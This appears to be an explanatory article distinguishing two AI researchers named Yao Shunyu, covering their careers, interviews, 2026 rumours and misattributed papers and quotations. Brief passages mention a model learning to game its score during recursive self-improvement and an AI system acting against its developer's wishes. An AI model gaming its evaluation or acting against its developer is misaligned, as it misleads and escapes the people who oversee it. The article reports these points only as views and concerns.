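In the interview he kept the 40% figure but stressed that China was not the main reason. He said Amodei was entitled to his personal views, but that pushing them so far as a chief executive was an emotional reaction. He also disliked how the company's culture had changed as it grew from 700 or 800 people to nearly 2,000, and complained about colleagues who spent their days discussing grand principles on Slack. Finally, he wanted to learn about areas where Anthropic did little work, such as image and video generation. These reasons may account for some of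 the undisclosed 60%, but he has never given a full breakdown.

### Google DeepMind

Yao chose Google because he wanted freedom to explore and a wider range of colleagues to learn from. He is a senior staff research scientist there. He said he had worked on details of the algorithms and data for recent Gemini models, including Gemini 3 Deep Think and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but again played down his own part.

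In early 2026, his two main projects were getting a model to carry out AI research, including training other models, and getting models to work on much longer tasks. The projects were closely connected because a research project soon produces more text than fits in a model's context, the limited amount it can take in at once. Yao wanted to train models on short contexts in a way that would let them handle tasks of almost any length.

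He compared this to how people forget what they had for dinner last night because it doesn't matter to what they are doing now. A model could similarly discard unimportant parts of its record, save useful parts to a file and retrieve them when needed. He thought this would certainly become possible in 2026, although nobody yet knew which method would work best.

### His views on AI research and jobs

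Xiaojun asked him about the agents researcher's claim that AI had entered its "second half". The physicist said he had never found the division into halves very clear, but he described the field in a similar way. He said researchers at the leading companies used to worry about whether a model could do something, and now found it harder to define what the model should do. He thought small differences on benchmarks such as SWE-bench were mostly noise.

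He also thinks individual researchers matter much less than they did when Google researchers invented the Transformer. In his view AI is a wave and researchers are only surfers, so someone else would have done his work if he hadn't. He calls AI research "simple", by which he means that researchers with enough computing power can test almost any idea, while high-energy physicists often can't test theirs.

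He is gloomier about jobs, and called himself a well-known pessimist. He described AI as a centralising technology that will make a few people more powerful while most lose what made them valuable. He said a tiny fraction of today's programmers might end up doing all the work for far higher pay, and gave one in a thousand as an illustration, not a forecast.

### His views on AI risk

Yao has called Anthropic's safety strategy very naive. As he described it, the company wants to build the best models so that others will listen to it about safety. He argued that several companies will have equally good models, and that a company that stops will lose influence while the rest carry on, with any rules it writes binding only itself. This criticism is separate from his objection to Anthropic's statements on China, and he has not given it as a reason for leaving.

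He would prefer a system that enforces itself, and gave nuclear weapons as an example. Several countries can destroy one another, so each has a reason to hold back. He did not explain how this would work for AI. Deterrence depends on knowing who attacked and on leaders who fear retaliation, so it offers little protection against an accident or an AI system that acts against its developer's wishes.

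His criticism of Anthropic is stronger than his alternative, because the leading companies' models are indeed close in ability. But a company can have influence without being far ahead, by publishing safety methods that others adopt or supporting laws that apply to everyone.

He recorded the interview in the first quarter of 2026, and it came out in May. In it, he predicted that AI would be able to complete a research project by itself within six to twelve months of the recording, or by early 2027 at the latest. The model would have to write the code, run the experiment, work out what went wrong and design the next one. He said models could already do many of these steps, but not the whole sequence.

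This is close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. When Google released Gemini 3.8 in September 2026, he called it a small step for models but a huge leap for recursive self-improvement, according to 冯. He discussed the subject later that month by video link at an AGI House event in China. 冯 quotes him as saying that recursive self-improvement goes beyond ordinary reinforcement learning or training a model on its own output, because AI helps design the training process and its goals. He thinks the hardest part is checking that an improvement is real and lasting, and that the model hasn't just learned to game its score.

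He had described the human version of this problem to Xiaojun. A researcher can find a change that makes training more efficient but slows the generation of attempts, and then report only the efficiency gain. He therefore values reliability above brilliance, and tests for it when hiring. Candidates get 24 hours to complete a reinforcement learning project, with AI tools allowed, and then answer questions for an hour. He said that those who left everything to the AI cannot explain what it did.

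## Where the two are mixed up, and which details settle it

The clearest mix-up in a news report concerns the physicist's move to Google DeepMind. In October 2025 the Chinese technology news site 36Kr ran an English version of a Chinese report on his departure from Anthropic. A warning not to confuse the two men became "it's Yao Shunyu, not Yao Shunyu" in English. The article then attributed the agents researcher's computer science background and authorship of "The Second Half" to "the former", the man who had left Anthropic.

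Translation probably caused the first problem. A Chinese sentence contrasting 姚顺宇 with 姚顺雨 is clear, but it stops making sense in pinyin because the two names are spelled the same. The swapped biography is harder to explain. The Chinese writer may have made the mistake, or the translator may have lost track of which man a sentence described, but neither is proven. Other Chinese coverage identified the right man. A DoNews headline on 9 October used 宇 and called him a legend of Tsinghua's physics department.

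The South China Morning Post handled the same story better by adding a paragraph about the other Yao. Tech Buzz China similarly labels its profile of the physicist "Different person from Tencent's Yao Shunyu".

The physicist attributes some of the confusion to where they studied. He told Xiaojun in their interview that people expect a computer scientist to go to Stanford and a physicist to go to Princeton, but that he and his friend "happened to do the opposite". A writer working from memory could easily swap their universities. The physicist said the biggest difference between them was that the agents researcher had studied computer science from the start, while he came to it partway through his career. 36Kr's English version reversed this difference.

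No second clear mix-up has turned up in an established outlet, nor has a photograph of the wrong man. Smaller websites are less careful. *Why Google DeepMind is winning the model talent war*, on ai-news-site-1ih.pages.dev, contrasts the physicist with "Yao Shunyu, the other 'Yao'" but gives no detail to identify either. It also presents the physicist's move as a path out of "Anthropic-style safety work", although the Anthropic contributions he lists are all in reinforcement learning and related training research.

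### The rumours of 2026

On 14 May 2026 Tencent denied that the agents researcher was about to leave, calling the claims "completely unfounded" (Yicai Global, 2026). 新浪网's *姚顺雨现身腾讯云AI大会，并首次回应为何加入腾讯* (2026) reports that, in the same statement, Tencent blamed self-published media accounts for a rumour that its "AI number one" (AI一号位) would soon resign, and reserved the right to take legal action.

The physicist's interview with Xiaojun was in the news that week. Tech Buzz China quotes Chinese articles about it from 11 and 13 May. According to 冯, the physicist said in an interview in the first half of the year that he probably wouldn't stay at Google for long. 冯 doesn't name the interview, but it was probably this one. A reader of English could therefore have read that one Yao Shunyu expected to leave his job and, within days, that the other's employer denied he was leaving.

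There is no evidence that somebody attached the physicist's remark to the wrong man. According to Tencent, the rumour identified its subject by his position at the company, which makes a confusion of names less likely. It also spread in Chinese, where the two names look different. Someone could still have confused them, because many people type Chinese by entering pinyin and choosing characters from a list, and 雨 and 宇 are both spelled "yu". An early version of the rumour that cited the Google remark or used 宇 would be evidence of a link, but none has surfaced.

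The agents researcher stayed at Tencent. On 8 October he sat beside Pony Ma (马化腾), the company's founder, when the Communist Party secretary of Guangdong province visited its headquarters. 深蓝财经 reported that he had by then also taken charge of Tencent's AI data department.

The rumours about the physicist concerned starting a company. On 30 September 冯 reported that investors were asking about the physicist's plans and, citing an unnamed source, that a leading venture capital firm had already been in touch with him. On 12 October the physicist wrote on social media that he had no current plans to raise money in China and was "just an ordinary researcher".

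A more detailed story followed, describing a company devoted to recursive self-improvement with a $2 billion valuation and an almost complete founding team. One co-founder was supposedly a senior Google DeepMind employee, and the team was reportedly approaching staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. On 3 November the physicist told the Chinese news outlet The Paper (澎湃) that he had not founded a company, still worked for Google DeepMind and did not know where the story came from, according to 凤凰网科技's *传姚顺宇筹备20亿美元RSI公司，本人回应来了* (2026).

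His November denial is much firmer than the October one, which covered only fundraising in China at that moment. Neither rules out a company later, and both are consistent with his reported remark about Google, since he could expect to leave without having founded anything. The November denial is good evidence of where he worked on 3 November 2026, but an article about a later start-up would need separate confirmation.

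### Other people called Shunyu Yao

The problem is bigger in academic databases, because many other researchers are also called Shunyu Yao. To assign each paper to the right person, which is called author disambiguation, people and programs look for links between papers, such as the same co-authors, university, email address or subject. They can mistakenly merge several people into one profile or split one person's work across several.

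The computer science bibliography dblp has not yet matched many of these papers to an author. It collects them in *Shunyu Yao* (2025), a page that its editors warn is "not intended to be the bibliography of an actual person". In May 2025 the page had 108 entries, with many works listed twice, as a preprint and in published form. The entries included ReAct, Tree of Thoughts, SWE-bench and tau-bench, along with papers on debris flows in Tibet, faults in electrical cables, harvesting a desert shrub called guayule, and solving a Rubik's Cube.

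The physicist is nearly absent from dblp's "Shunyu Yao" page. Because dblp covers published computer science, it lists neither his 2018 physics paper on the skin effect nor his work on Claude. Someone looking there for the former Anthropic researcher would mostly find other people's work.

Co-authors are the best guide to which Shunyu Yao wrote each paper on the list. Most of the papers clearly by the agents researcher list Karthik Narasimhan, his doctoral supervisor, as a co-author. Miao Zhang, Yongri Piao and Huchuan Lu write with a Shunyu Yao who works on salient object detection (finding the part of an image that most attracts attention). Neng Fan writes with one who applies mathematics to planning problems, including the guayule harvest.

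Some papers about language models carry the name Shunyu Yao but are by neither of the two well-known men. *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, lists a Shunyu Yao among its authors, along with Jie Hu and Dan Liu. The same three names appear on a 2022 paper about detecting opinions in text. In 2022 the agents researcher was publishing with Narasimhan and the physicist was still working in physics, so the survey's Shunyu Yao is almost certainly someone else.

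Other papers are harder to assign. *OS-Copilot* (2024) is about agents that operate a computer, which is the agents researcher's subject, but none of its seven other authors worked on ReAct, Tree of Thoughts, SWE-bench or tau-bench. The subject makes him a plausible author, but the university or email address printed on the paper would be much better evidence.

Automatic profiles can hide this uncertainty. Rankless's *Shunyu Yao* profile, which uses data from the open research database OpenAlex, lists 20 papers and 364 citations for one scholar. The co-authors it names include Zhang, Piao and Lu, from the group that studies images, but it also lists several papers on language processing. The profile appears to have merged at least two people, so its totals can't be used to measure either man's work.

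### Details that identify each man

Some details are enough to decide which man a source means. Others seem specific but fit both.

| Detail | The agents researcher (姚顺雨) | The physicist (姚顺宇) | Value as a clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last character | 雨 (rain) | 宇 (universe) | Strong, barring a typing error |
| Doctorate | Princeton, computer science | Stanford, physics | Strong |
| Tsinghua class | Yao Class | "Ji Class", for fundamental science | Strong |
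| Employer, October 2024 to early September 2025 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Strong |
| Employer in November 2026 | Tencent | Google DeepMind | Strong |
| Co-authors | Karthik Narasimhan, John Yang, Carlos Jimenez | Zhong Wang, Fei Song | Strong for papers |
| Personal site | Has "The Second Half" | Has the departure post; address begins "alfredyao" | Strong |
| The name Vinces Yao | Yes | No | Strong when present |
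| Entered Tsinghua in 2015 | Yes | Yes | None |
| Left a US lab in September 2025 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Weak unless the lab is named |
| Has worked at Google | As an intern, during the ReAct work | As an employee since September 2025 | Weak without a date |
| Interviewed by Xiaojun | Yes | Yes | Weak without a date or title |
| Joined an AGI event in China by video link | AGI-Next | AGI House, September 2026 | Weak unless the event is named |

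The name Vinces helps only when a source uses it, as IT之家 does. Its absence doesn't point to the physicist.

An employer is a good clue only when it comes with a date. "Yao Shunyu of Google" could describe the agents researcher in 2022, when he interned there, or the physicist in 2026. Journalists also keep identifying people by their old jobs. Yicai Global still introduced the agents researcher as a former OpenAI researcher in May 2026, five months after Tencent announced his new post.

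Reports of how long someone held a job are less reliable than reports of where he worked. 凤凰周刊 reports that the agents researcher spent nearly two years at OpenAI, but he was there for about 15 months at most. A reader who trusted the longer figure might think the article and the agents researcher's own pages described different people.

Naming the current employer would also stop being enough to tell the two men apart if the physicist joined Tencent, where the agents researcher works. "Yao Shunyu of Tencent" would then fit both, and a source would have to add a job title or an earlier employer. When Xiaojun asked the physicist whether the agents researcher had repeatedly tried to recruit him, the physicist answered, "maybe he does, I guess". He said he hadn't joined any Chinese company because he wanted to learn something new more than he wanted to lead a project.

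### Four worked examples

One English transcript site lists the physicist's interview under a title that begins "Yao Shunyu: Let Me Go a Little Crazy!" and later mentions training models. Neither the title nor the host, Xiaojun, is enough to identify him, because both men train models and the agents researcher had already appeared on her show. In the first minute, she introduces her guest as the Yao Shunyu who used to be at Anthropic and is now at Google DeepMind, which identifies him as the physicist. Her introduction is better evidence than the summary above the transcript, which lists Gemini and DeepMind as if they were separate employers.

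Physics in a paper doesn't prove that the physicist wrote it. dblp lists *Quantum Energy Teleportation versus Information Teleportation* (2024), by Jinzhao Wang and Shunyu Yao, in the journal *Quantum*. This paper is very probably the physicist's. He told Xiaojun that he had worked on quantum information at Stanford, where he was until 2024, so both the subject and the date fit. Readers can check this against the publication list he maintains.

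The Shunyu Yao who co-wrote *Modeling Expectation Violation in Intuitive Physics with Coarse Probabilistic Object Representations* (2019) is likely the agents researcher, even though the title contains the word "physics". Psychologists and AI researchers study intuitive physics, the everyday sense of how objects should behave, such as the expectation that a ball still exists after it rolls behind a screen. His coauthors include Jiajun Wu and Josh Tenenbaum, and all three names also appear on a 2018 computer vision paper. 深蓝财经 names Wu (吴佳俊) as a mentor of the agents researcher during his Tsinghua years.

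The third example is *Multi-Objective Evolution of Heuristic Using Large Language Model*, which appeared at AAAI 2025, a major AI conference. A heuristic is a rule of thumb for finding a good solution when checking every possibility would take too long. The first author is Shunyu Yao, and a reader might assume this is the agents researcher because the paper is about language models.

The AAAI paper belongs to a third Shunyu Yao, whose consistent record in optimisation matches neither man's career. The other authors are Fei Liu, Xi Lin, Zhichao Lu, Zhenkun Wang and Qingfu Zhang, none of whom worked on the agents researcher's best-known papers. Four of the five had written with a Shunyu Yao in 2023 on using language models to solve problems with several competing goals. Wang and Zhang also wrote a 2024 paper with a Shunyu Yao on solving such problems with reinforcement learning. The dates alone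 don't rule out the agents researcher, who was at OpenAI when the preprint came out in September 2024, while the physicist was between Stanford and Anthropic.

Readers can check quotations about why the physicist left Anthropic against Yao's own post, which is short, public and in English. zpoos.pages.dev's *Star AI Researcher Departs Anthropic Over 'Anti-China' Stance* (2025) quotes him as writing, in a statement on his website, that a company's treatment of his homeland as an adversary had created "an impossible tension". The post contains no such sentence. Yao instead wrote, "I strongly disagree with the anti-china statements Anthropic has made".

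Other details in the same article are wrong. It gives his age as 34, although 冯 gives his year of birth as 1997. It says he joined Anthropic in 2023, but he started on 1 October 2024. It also credits him with work on constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow written principles, which isn't among the contributions he lists. The South China Morning Post's name appears at the top of the article, but that doesn't show that the newspaper printed the quotation.

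A paraphrase can also end up in quotation marks. 冯 correctly reports that the physicist split his reasons 40% and 60%, but quotes the 40% as a "fundamental disagreement over values" (价值观的根本分歧). That phrase isn't in the post either, and it is broader than his objection to Anthropic's statements about China. An English-language writer who translated it back from Chinese would be quoting words he didn't use in the post.
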